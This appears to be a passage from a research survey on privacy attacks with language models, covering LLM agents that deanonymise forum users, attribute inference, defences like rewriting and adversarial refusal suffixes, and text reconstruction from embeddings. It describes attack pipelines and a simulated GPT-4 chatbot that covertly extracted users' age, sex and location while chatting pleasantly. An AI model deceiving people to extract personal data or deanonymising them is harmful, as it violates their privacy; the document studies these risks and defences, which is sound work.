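An attacker who has inferred a writer's city, age and job may be able to identify the writer. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated this step. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and gave a description of each person to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no answer. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

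A pipeline for larger searches starts from a known person and looks for that person's pseudonymous account. A language model first summarises what each account reveals about its owner. An encoder turns the summaries into embeddings, and a similarity search picks the 100 accounts closest to the target. Language models then choose the best candidate, compare it with the target in detail and assign the match a confidence level. The attacker keeps only the matches above a confidence threshold.

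Lermen and colleagues ran this pipeline on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They set the threshold so that 99 per cent of the matches it kept were correct (precision), and the pipeline found 45 per cent of the true matches (recall). The embedding search alone found 4.4 per cent, and a method adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings found 0.1 per cent.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that recall would be lower for more careful users, since people who link their accounts openly have probably made little effort to hide. They also tried the agent on published interviews with 33 scientists whose names had been withheld. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not confirm this.

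A second difficulty is that every LinkedIn profile in the large test had a matching account. In practice, most people an attacker looks for may have none. Let π be the share of targets who do have a match. Lermen and colleagues show that

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is the share of matchable targets whom the attacker identifies correctly, and FMR is the share of these targets for whom the attacker picks the wrong account. FPIR is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names somebody. Suppose TPR is 50 per cent and both error rates are 2 per cent. Then 96 per cent of the attacker's answers are right if every target has a match, but only 20 per cent are right if one target in a hundred has a match.

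When few targets have a match, an attacker can compensate by answering only when very confident. In a separate test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attack could still find 9 per cent of true matches at 90 per cent precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it requires no more than about one false identification per million people without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such people. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be only about 4 per cent, yet a test of that size would show no false identifications more than a third of the time. The results for people known to have a second account are much more reliable than this estimate for people who probably don't have one.

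### How well people anticipate and block inference

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people in the United States four comments each from SynthPAI and asked them to rate how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes. Participants recognised the inferable attribute 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60 per cent, and worst on occupation, at 21 per cent.

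The researchers then told participants the attribute and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28 per cent of their rewrites worked, compared with half of ChatGPT's under the same instructions. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details, succeeded 24 per cent of the time when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12 per cent when it made them vaguer, counting only the texts in which it found something to change.

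People rewriting comments often changed the wording but left the clue in place. One comment began "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" One participant deleted only "career-wise", which hid nothing, while another succeeded by changing "MBA" to "getting my degree". Paraphrasing was the most common strategy in a sample of 124 rewrites, but it worked 37 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for replacing a detail with something more general and 63 per cent for deleting it. The researchers had tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates can be used to compare the strategies but not to estimate how often each would succeed in general.

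### Rewriting text with a model's help

Commercial anonymisers look for details such as names, places and dates. Staab and colleagues ran one on the Reddit comments in their dataset, and GPT-4's accuracy at inferring the writer's location fell only from 86 to 55 per cent. The tool worked best where the writer had stated the fact outright. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent on the labels that annotators had found easiest, but only from 69 to 62 per cent on the hardest, because the tool did not remove clues in dialect and context.

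A newer approach uses two language models. The first guesses an attribute from the text and explains its guess, the second rewrites the passages that revealed it, and the cycle repeats. Staab and colleagues published a version of this in 2025. Yan and colleagues refined it in a method called TRACE, which also gives the rewriting model a list of the words that receive the most attention from a small open model when it is about to guess the attribute, and a step-by-step account of how an attacker would reason from the text to the answer.

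Their second method, RPS, leaves the text as it is and adds a short string of tokens at the end, chosen to make the attacker's model refuse. The search for this suffix s maximises

J(s) = log p(first token is "I") + β × log p(second token signals refusal)

so that the reply starts with something like "I cannot". Here p is the probability that the attacker's model gives to a token, and β sets the weight of the second term. The program swaps tokens in the suffix at random and keeps the changes that raise the score.

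The table shows how often attacks on SynthPAI succeeded when GPT-4o did the rewriting. RPS needs the attacked model's token probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could not apply it to the closed models.

| Attacker's model | No defence | 2025 method | TRACE | RPS alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% | Not applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 43.9% | 34.7% | Not applicable |
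| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 35.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 41.5% | 27.0% | 23.7% | 5.6% |

TRACE halves the stronger models' success at inferring attributes but still leaves a third of the attributes exposed. Its lead over the 2025 method varies, and it did one point worse than that method on another set of synthetic comments, where GPT-4o was used for both the attack and the rewriting.

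Some of the remaining successes may be guesswork. With Llama 2 13B as the attacker, TRACE reduced accuracy on location from 74 to 7 per cent, but accuracy on gender only from 79 to 53 per cent. The gender result is close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing between two options, though Yan and colleagues take it as a sign that rewriting is not enough.

The near-zero results for RPS exaggerate its protection. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess at random, which Yan and colleagues calculate would succeed for about 14 to 16 per cent of the SynthPAI attributes. The attacker can also delete the suffix or switch to another model. Suffixes did transfer between several small open models, but this is weak evidence that they would work on the much larger models an attacker could now choose.

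For models that tend to answer anyway, Yan and colleagues designed a suffix that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 58 to 10 per cent. But if an attribute has only two values, an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the answer. Rewriting the text is sounder protection because it removes the evidence, whichever model the attacker uses.

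### Whether inference from public text violates privacy

One view is that using a model to analyse a person's public posts takes nothing from that person. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends what it calls the "Inference Principle": someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. The Melbourne commuter published the comment, and any reader who knew about hook turns could have drawn the same conclusion. It is hard to see why drawing it with a model should be wrong if drawing it unaided is not.

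The opposing view draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of a particular social setting. A woman who mentions her insulin pump on a patients' forum is talking to other patients. If an insurer combines the remark with her home town and job, and uses the result to set her premium, it moves the fact into a setting with different norms. On this theory, this move is the harm, even though anyone could read the original post.

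The two sides disagree about what a person gives up by posting. If publishing a sentence also releases everything that can be inferred from it, then the commuter has disclosed a home city. That disclosure is hard to call voluntary, because people in the survey by Wang and colleagues could barely tell which facts their words revealed. A defender of the Inference Principle can answer that people have never had a right to stop others from drawing conclusions just because they failed to foresee them.

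The Inference Principle and contextual integrity also differ on whether scale matters. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could always have used the same clues. The hours of work this took protected people, but an agent now does that work for a few dollars. The Inference Principle treats a million cheap inferences as a million permissible acts. Contextual integrity can treat them differently, because the norms of online forums developed when hardly anyone would have spent the time to make such inferences.

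Even if the Inference Principle is right, it covers only information that the attacker obtained legitimately. It doesn't justify analysing leaked chat logs, and it doesn't clearly excuse a chatbot that gets people to talk about themselves under false pretences. Staab and colleagues simulated such a chatbot with GPT-4, which chatted pleasantly while secretly trying to learn the other party's age, sex and location, and got 59 per cent of them right. In the cases that Huang and colleagues studied, the user had published nothing, because the assistant had put the clues in the message.

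## Reading attributes directly from embeddings and hidden states

An attacker who has copied the clinic's vector database has only a list of numbers for each note, not messages to paste into a prompt. A short calculation on Anna's vector can be enough to learn whether she has diabetes, without turning the vector back into text.

### Why embeddings carry facts nobody asked for

Developers train many encoders by contrastive learning, which uses pairs of texts that occur together, such as neighbouring sentences in a book. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, studied encoders of this kind. During training, the encoder has to pick out the true neighbour x⁺ of a sentence x from a set that also contains 800 other sentences. It gives the neighbour the probability

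Pr[x⁺ | x] = exp(φ(x) · φ(x⁺)) / Σ exp(φ(x) · φ(x′))

where the sum runs over every sentence x′ in the set. Training raises this probability by moving the vectors of neighbours together and pushing the others away. Anything that neighbours have in common helps. They usually share a topic, but they also share an author, so texts in the same style end up close together even though nobody labelled the authors.

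Models trained with labels also learn information that their task does not require, which Song and Shmatikov (2019) called "overlearning" in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. In their best-known example, a model was trained only to classify faces as male or female, but its hidden states also revealed a person's race.

Reading one fact is easier than rebuilding the text because the attacker has fewer possibilities to tell apart. Identifying one of ten equally likely diagnoses takes about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). Identifying eight words drawn independently from a vocabulary of 10,000 would take about 106 bits. Real sentences take fewer bits because words help predict one another, but they still take far more than a diagnosis. An attacker can also distinguish diabetics from everyone else using vectors that don't precisely encode the date, the dose or the doctor.

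### Classifiers and nearest labels

An attacker who has some labelled examples can train a classifier. The attacker takes texts whose attribute is known, obtains their embeddings and fits a small model that predicts the attribute from the vector. In the simplest version, the probability that a vector v belongs to a diabetic patient is

Pr[diabetes | v] = σ(w · v + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting w finds a direction in which diabetic patients' vectors differ from the rest.

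Without labelled examples, the attacker can embed the candidate answers themselves and pick the one nearest to the target. Suppose embeddings had only two entries and Anna's note had the vector e = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder places the word "diabetes" at (0.8, 0.6) and "fracture" at (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosines are simply

cos(e, diabetes) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

cos(e, fracture) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

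and the attacker answers "diabetes". Both methods need the encoder that produced Anna's vector, or a good substitute, because a different encoder would put "diabetes" somewhere else.

Nearest-label matching always picks a label from its list, so if Anna's note is about asthma and asthma is not listed, it may return "diabetes". It also works only for attributes that a label can describe, so it is poorly suited to recognising a stranger's writing style. A classifier can learn a style from examples, but it also learns how common each answer is, so its accuracy means little unless it is compared with an imputation baseline.

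*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) uses nearest-label matching to test embeddings translated from one encoder's space to another's. It counts a success if any of a document's true attributes is among the k nearest labels, so a document with many attributes is easier to match by chance than a document with one.

### Overlearning, authorship and medical text

To measure overlearning, Song and Shmatikov trained models for simple tasks and then trained classifiers on the hidden states just before the output. For a face model trained to predict sex, the classifier identified race correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for always guessing the most common race. Sex and race were almost uncorrelated in the photographs, so the model's intended output could not explain the gain. When the researchers trained the face model on people of a single race, the attack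 was still 61 to 62 per cent accurate on photographs of all four races, so the model had evidently learned general features of faces.

They also tried to remove the extra information by training each model against a simulated attacker. On tweets, this reduced the model's accuracy at its own task, guessing the writer's age, from 76 to 58 per cent, while the attack's accuracy at identifying the writer fell only from 38 to 34 per cent. On photographs of places, it reduced the attack's accuracy from 31 to 13 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy at the model's own task. These results fit their conclusion that overlearning is unavoidable for some tasks, but not all.

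Their attacker had a labelled dataset half the size of the model's training data. Song and Raghunathan allowed theirs only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. They trained encoders on half of a collection of 14,000 books, then took sentences from the other half and tried to identify which of 100 to 800 authors had written each one. A linear classifier on the contrastive embeddings was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as both classifiers on embeddings trained in other ways and earlier methods of identifying authors.

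The vector helped the attacker because the encoder had already learned from 40 million sentences, which the attacker did not have to supply, though a vector cannot contain more information about the author than the sentence it came from. Style may not explain all of the attack's success, since sentences by one author can come from the same novel and share its characters and setting.

The same paper tested whether an attacker could recover the words of a sentence without their order. This took much more data. The attacker sent 200,000 sentences from the book collection through the encoder and trained a network to predict which words each one contained. Across four encoders, the F1 score was between 55 and 74 per cent. When the attacker trained on 800,000 Wikipedia sentences instead, the score was only two to four points lower, so the attacker did not need texts similar to the target's.

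A simpler network that predicted each word separately found only 26 to 49 per cent of the words, but 81 to 96 per cent of the words it predicted were correct. An attacker looking for one revealing word might prefer this network.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, attacked eight language models in case studies on more obviously sensitive material: identity, genetic, medical and location data. From BERT embeddings of patients' medical descriptions, an attacker with almost no prior knowledge could identify the exact site of the disease with about 75 per cent accuracy. Song and Raghunathan note that this work focused on inputs with a known structure, which makes recovery easier. For example, each position in a DNA sequence is one of four letters, so a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

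### Hidden states in a model shared between computers

Some services divide a large language model among several participants, each of whom runs a few layers and passes the hidden states to the next. Operators commonly assume that the user's prompt stays private because participants exchange only hidden states. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what a curious participant could learn from one layer while following the rules.

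The participant has a list of candidate words, such as the names of ten drugs, and makes a few queries to obtain their vectors at that layer. The attack then applies nearest-label matching to the prompt's hidden states, one vector per token.

Plain cosine similarity works badly on these vectors because a few dominant directions make them all look alike, to a degree that varies from layer to layer. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), for instance, have a cosine of 0.98. Without the large entry that they share, they point in opposite directions. The attack therefore ranks the directions by how much of the prompt's hidden states lies along them and removes the strongest until the remainder is spread evenly enough. It measures evenness as

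PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

evenness = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

where λᵢ is the spread along direction i and d is the number of dimensions. If all the spread lies in one direction, PR is 1 and the evenness is 0. If it is equal in every direction, PR is d and the evenness is 1. The researchers set the threshold at 0.1 for two GPT models and 0.02 for Qwen3-4B, so the attack can remove a different number of directions for each prompt and layer. It removes the same directions from the candidates' vectors.

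Long words cause another problem because language models split them into several tokens. "Amoxicillin" becomes "Am", "oxic" and "illin", none of which means the drug on its own. The attack averages the vectors of the candidate's three tokens, then slides a three-token window along the prompt and averages the vectors inside it. Each candidate's score is its highest cosine similarity with any window, and the attack picks the candidate with the highest score.

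Lyu and colleagues looked for reviewers' countries in airline reviews, drug names in US prescription records and articles of law in human-rights judgments. For countries and drugs, they used ten equally common candidates, so random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the attack's first choice was correct in the two 36-layer models.

| Model | Layer | Country | Drug | Article of law |
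|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-large | 6 | 98.0% | 66.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-large | 18 | 89.9% | 95.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-large | 30 | 73.7% | 99.7% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 80.8% | 83.2% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 23.2% | 64.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 82.8% | 99.0% | 57.8% |

At every depth, at least one kind of word was vulnerable. When dominant directions were not removed, accuracy on countries and drugs fell to between 10 and 15 per cent, close to guessing. Omitting the sliding window made little difference for countries, but it reduced the smallest model's accuracy on drugs from 94 to 52 per cent.

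These scores measure how well the attack detects a word that appears in the prompt, not whether it could deduce diabetes from a list of symptoms. The attacker also sees far more than someone who stole stored embeddings would, because an average prescription record has 505 tokens and the attacker gets a vector for each. Nearly all the detailed scores for countries and drugs are multiples of 1/99 or 1/95, which suggests about 100 test records of each kind, so gaps of a few points mean little.

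The results on articles of law are harder to interpret. GPT-large reached 98.6 per cent accuracy at layer 6, but its AUC was only 0.81. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper does not report how evenly the articles were distributed. If one article was very common and the attack tended to predict it, accuracy could be high even if the scores separated the articles only moderately well.

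### Demographics in scans and conversations

How much medical image embeddings reveal about a person depends heavily on the encoder. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) trained classifiers to predict sex from the embeddings of five models, none of which had been trained to predict it. Balanced accuracy, which gives men and women equal weight, ranged from 68 to 91 per cent on one dataset and from 69 to 95 per cent on another. Always guessing the same sex would score 50 per cent. The models whose embeddings revealed sex most accurately were not necessarily those that made it easiest to link two scans of the same person.

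Evidence from conversations is more mixed. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) appended an unfinished sentence about the user's attribute to each conversation and trained linear classifiers on the hidden state of the last token. Accuracy was high, but the conversations were synthetic. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained similar classifiers on a dataset of conversations labelled with users' demographics. These classifiers generally did better than guessing in some later layers, but their macro F1, which weights all groups equally, mostly stayed below 0.3. Synthetic conversations probably contain more obvious clues than ordinary ones.

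In the same study, a language model asked directly to identify users' demographics chose "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. These are the majority groups, so some of its correct answers were probably just imputation.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares published results on hidden states with what the input text alone can predict. The text alone predicted users' age, gender, education and status about as well as the hidden states did. This weakens the claim that the model infers something beyond the wording, but it does little to reduce the privacy risk, because an attacker who has the hidden states but not the text can still learn these attributes.

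### What leaks, by kind

Exact numbers seem to be harder to read from embeddings than other kinds of information. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 text encoders on searches involving financial figures, and the encoders struggled with decimals, large whole numbers and numbers containing commas. A stolen embedding may therefore reveal that a note reports a blood-sugar reading, but not whether the value was 8.6 or 6.8. This evidence is indirect, though, because the paper tested search, and an attacker who trains a model specifically to recover digits might do better.

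The articles of law in the study by Lyu and colleagues, which often differ only by a number, fit this pattern. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.81 for these articles and was at least 0.87 for drugs.

| Kind of information | Recovered from | Result | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Hidden states of an image model | Type of scene: 31% | Most common type: 1% | Song and Shmatikov |
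| Named entities | Token-level hidden states | Country, of ten: 23–98% | Chance: 10% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Demographics | Hidden states of a face model | Race: 62% | Most common: 43% | Song and Shmatikov |
| Demographics | Hidden states of a model of patient mortality | Age, in nine ranges: 33% | Most common: 16% | Song and Shmatikov |
| Demographics | Brain-scan embeddings | Sex: 68–95% | Chance: 50% | *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* |
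| Authorship | Hidden states of a tweet model | Writer, of 151: 38% | Most common: 7% | Song and Shmatikov |
| Authorship | Hidden states of a review model | Writer, of 137: 33% | Most common: 16% | Song and Shmatikov |
| Health terms | BERT embeddings | Site of disease: about 75% | Attacker had almost no prior knowledge | Pan and colleagues |
| Health terms | Token-level hidden states | Drug, of ten: 64–99.7% | Chance: 10% | Lyu and colleagues |
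| Exact numbers | Text embeddings | Poor for long numbers and decimals | Search test rather than attack | *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* |

The percentages in the results column can't be used to rank the leaks, because some attributes are easier to guess than others. The 62 per cent for race is twice the 31 per cent for type of scene, but always guessing the most common race gives 43 per cent, while always guessing the most common scene gives almost nothing. The two authorship scores are similar, but nearly half of the score on reviews could come from always naming the most frequent reviewer. The attacks on named entities and health terms score well partly because the attacker chose from a short list. Full reconstruction, which can recover names without a list, is a harder test.

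### When another fact already gives the attribute away

A common value can inflate a score, and so can a correlation between the private attribute and something the attacker already knows. Hospitals sometimes share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings may also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, but because the tube is a common treatment for the condition, anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about it.

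He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, calculate how good that guess is. Let β be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, minus the share of patients without a tube who have one. Then the diagnosis alone achieves

AUC = ½ + |β|/2

If the shares are 80 and 20 per cent, β is 0.6 and the AUC is 0.8 without using any embedding. An attack on the embeddings that also scores 0.8 may have recovered only the diagnosis.

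An attack that infers from an embedding whether a patient has a tube may be using more than the patient's diagnosis. To check, He and colleagues compare only patients with the same diagnosis, so that the diagnosis can't help the attack. They did this after applying LEACE, a method that removes the average difference between the embeddings of patients with and without a tube. A standard attack on the altered embeddings did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, which would usually count as a sign of safety. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the embeddings still revealed who had a tube. The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities, and the gap between the standard test and the within-group comparison grew as the two attributes became more strongly linked.

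## Reconstructing text from its embedding

An attacker can use a classifier to infer from the embedding of Anna's note that she has diabetes, but the classifier only predicts labels chosen in advance. To learn other details, such as which doctor she saw or when she fell ill, the attacker has to reconstruct the note's text from its embedding.

### The search for a matching text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, state the task as a search for the text whose own embedding is most similar to the stolen vector e:

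x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and "argmax" means the x that gives the highest value. An attacker who can query the encoder can score any candidate by embedding it and computing the cosine. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens, which is too many to try.

An embedding vector of 768 numbers has more than enough room to identify any 32-token text. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000), so 32 tokens take at most about 480 bits. The vector stores each number with 32 bits, so it holds 24,576 bits, enough for about 1,640 tokens by this count.

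An embedding can be large enough to store a text even if the encoder doesn't preserve it. For example, if an encoder gave every text the same vector, that vector would take up just as much storage but reveal nothing about the text. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that encoders commonly average the vectors of individual tokens, so different texts can in principle have the same embedding. If an encoder simply averaged fixed word vectors, "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" would be indistinguishable. In modern encoders, each token's vector also depends on its position and neighbours, so the two averages normally differ. Experiments are needed to determine whether they differ enough for an attacker to recover the wording.

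### From sets of words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan's 2020 attack recovered more than half of a sentence's words, but not their order. They tried two approaches. If the attacker has the encoder's parameters, the search can use gradients. The attacker fills each position with a blend of every word in the vocabulary, adjusts the proportions until the embedding is close to e, and then picks the word with the largest share. This works poorly on deep encoders, because sentences with similar meanings have nearly the same embedding. Song and Raghunathan therefore trained a simple map from the final embedding back to an earlier layer and ran the search there.

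When they had only black-box access, they instead trained networks on pairs of texts and their embeddings. They left recovering whole sentences as an open problem and suggested that language models might help.

Li and colleagues took up that idea in an attack called GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack). They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to write out the original text, and gave it the embedding in the place where it would normally receive its first token. Training minimises

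L = −Σ log Pr(wᵢ | φ(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the i-th token of the text x. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each correct token, given the vector and the tokens before it.

Li and colleagues tested GEIA on five encoders, using chat messages of about 12 words and Wikipedia-based texts of about 18. GEIA recovered about 40 per cent of the names of people, places and other entities in the chat messages and 15 per cent in the Wikipedia texts. The earlier word-set methods recovered less than 3 per cent and mostly returned words such as "the" and "to". To check that these results depended on the embedding, they gave a similar language model the first word of each chat message and the conversation so far, but no embedding. This model reproduced 23 per cent of the original words, compared with 60 to 72 per cent for GEIA.

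Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, repeated the experiments and got scores for GEIA within one or two per cent of the original scores. But the word-set methods did better than Li and colleagues had reported, so the original comparison probably overstated GEIA's lead.

### How vec2text corrects its guesses

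GEIA never checks whether the text it has written would produce the vector it started from. Morris and colleagues built that check into their method, vec2text, which works as follows:

1. A language model trained on text–embedding pairs writes a first guess, x⁽⁰⁾, from the target vector e.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its embedding, ê⁽⁰⁾ = φ(x⁽⁰⁾).
3. A second model, the corrector, receives e, ê⁽⁰⁾, the difference e − ê⁽⁰⁾ and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess, x⁽¹⁾.
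4. The attacker embeds x⁽¹⁾ and runs the corrector again, for up to 50 rounds in the paper.

Morris and colleagues trained the corrector to turn the first model's guesses at known texts into the real texts. Although it learned to make a single correction, an attacker can apply it repeatedly to keep improving a guess.

One of their examples is a sentence from Wikipedia that gives a German painter's date and place of birth. The table shows how those details changed from round to round.

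| Round | Date of birth | Place of birth | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

By the third round, the reconstruction had every fact right and was missing only a comma, but it would still fail under exact match.

The attacker can also run a beam search, which keeps several guesses after each round. With a beam of width b, the corrector generates b new versions of each of the b current guesses, and the attacker keeps the b versions whose embeddings are closest to e. At a width of 8, the attacker embeds up to 64 candidates per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds.

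Vec2text succeeds mostly because it re-embeds its guesses. In a test without beam search, it reproduced 52 per cent of 32-token texts exactly after 50 rounds. A version that could revise its guesses but never received their embeddings reproduced 4 per cent. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. Vec2text still reproduced half the texts exactly after 20 rounds when it started from random tokens.

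### What vec2text recovered

Morris and colleagues attacked GTR, an open encoder designed for search, and text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial encoder from OpenAI. The table shows the share of texts that vec2text reproduced exactly. In each case the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts.

| Encoder and texts | Length in tokens | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
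|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, Wikipedia passages | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002, web passages | About 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002, web passages | About 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The 92 per cent exact recovery rate that other papers often quote therefore applies to short passages, an open encoder and the most thorough search. The attack recovered only 8 per cent of longer passages exactly, but its reconstructions had an average token F1 of 84 per cent, so the remaining passages were not necessarily safe.

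The researchers also tried Vec2text on hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR. The dataset's publishers had removed the patients' real names, so the researchers used a version with fake names inserted and kept only the notes that contained one. Vec2text recovered 89 per cent of the full names, although it reproduced only 26 per cent of the notes exactly. Its first guess contained 11 per cent of the names, so most of the recovered names came from the later corrections. The attack did worst on detailed medical terms such as "hypoxic" and best on general ones such as "transferred".

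Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran many of these tests in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They got 94 per cent where Morris and colleagues had reported 92, and 8.1 per cent where the original figure was 8.0. They used the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released, so their results confirm the measurements but do not show that someone else could train an equally good inverter.

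Morris and colleagues had not released their inverter for 32-token texts embedded with ada-002, so Seputis and colleagues used the one for texts of up to 128 tokens. The share of exact reconstructions fell from 60.9 to 4.8 per cent. An attacker evidently cannot rely on one inverter for every kind of text.

Seputis and colleagues also attacked the embeddings of 3,000 real passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three levels of strength. The ada-002 inverter, which was not trained on passwords, recovered 36 per cent of the easy ones, 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones. Passwords have no grammar and little context to help a language model guess, so the vector must have supplied much of the spelling. However, one of the two hard passwords they print is a run of words followed by a digit rather than a random string, and passwords like that may account for the 4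 per cent.

The GTR inverter recovered no passwords. Seputis and colleagues suggest that its smaller training set may be the reason. Another possible reason is that it was trained only on passages cut to 32 tokens, whereas even the hard passwords averaged 11 tokens.

### Inversion without a separate inverter for each encoder

Vec2text needs a new pair of models for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this with ZSinvert, a method that uses an ordinary language model to propose text and the encoder only to score it. ZSinvert starts with the prompt "tell me a story". At each step, the language model suggests 30 next tokens for each of 30 unfinished texts. The attacker embeds all the extended texts and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. When a text is complete, the attacker asks the language model to write a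 similar sentence and runs the search again from there.

The result is often close to the target in meaning but uses different words, so ZSinvert has a correction model that takes several attempts as input and predicts the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained it in ten minutes on attempts to invert 400 documents embedded with the Contriever encoder. It worked on three other encoders without retraining. With GTR, for instance, it raised the token F1 from 32 to 54 per cent.

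ZSinvert's final token-level F1 was between 50 and 60 per cent on 32-token web passages across all four encoders. Vec2text had reached 99 per cent with the GTR encoder, though on Wikipedia passages. ZSinvert is less accurate but more convenient, because an attacker can use it on a newly released encoder.

Zhang and colleagues also say it needs far fewer queries than vec2text, but this depends on how many texts the attacker wants to invert. With their paper's settings, one pass over a 32-token text scores about 28,000 candidates, and nine passes score about 250,000. Vec2text needs at least five million queries to train, but no more than about 3,200 per text after that. By this rough count, vec2text uses fewer queries overall once there are a few dozen texts.

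To test whether rough reconstructions still reveal secrets, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the openings of Enron emails from their embeddings and asked GPT-4 whether each result leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 answered yes for 82 to 92 per cent of emails, depending on the encoder, even though the token F1 was as low as 22 per cent. One garbled reconstruction still showed that someone was being congratulated on a promotion to "MD". But revealing only an email's general subject would count as leaking "any information", and the test had no control in which GPT-4 judged reconstructions of unrelated emails.

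*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs text without needing to query the encoder during the attack. The method starts with 32 blank positions and predicts all their tokens at once. In one version, it then blanks the lowest-confidence predictions and predicts those tokens again from the rest of the text. The target vector rescales and shifts the internal values of every layer of the model. The method produces a reconstruction in eight passes.

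The attacker still needs access to the encoder beforehand, because each encoder requires its own attack model trained on two million text–embedding pairs. Once that model is trained, the attack continues to work even if the encoder's owner blocks the attacker or withdraws the encoder.

The paper's highest token accuracy, 81.3 per cent, comes from texts in the training data. Xiao warns against reading it as performance on new texts, although the summary on Xiao's website gives the figure without that warning. The best exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1 per cent. Xiao attributes the gap between this method and vec2text to a lack of feedback, since the method never checks whether its text would produce the target vector. This fits the experiment by Morris and colleagues in which vec2text without feedback reconstructed only 4 per cent of texts exactly.

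### Current commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is newer than ada-002, along with Mistral's mistral-embed and the older GTR. They used 800 English texts of each of five kinds, each 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed five rounds of correction without beam search. The table shows the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

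| Texts | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The newer encoders were easier to invert than GTR on all five kinds of text. Elaasar and Lopes trained each inverter only once, and another run might have turned out better or worse, so the differences between encoders are less certain than they look. They also warn that the encoders differ in too many ways to attribute the easier inversion to the newer encoders' longer vectors.

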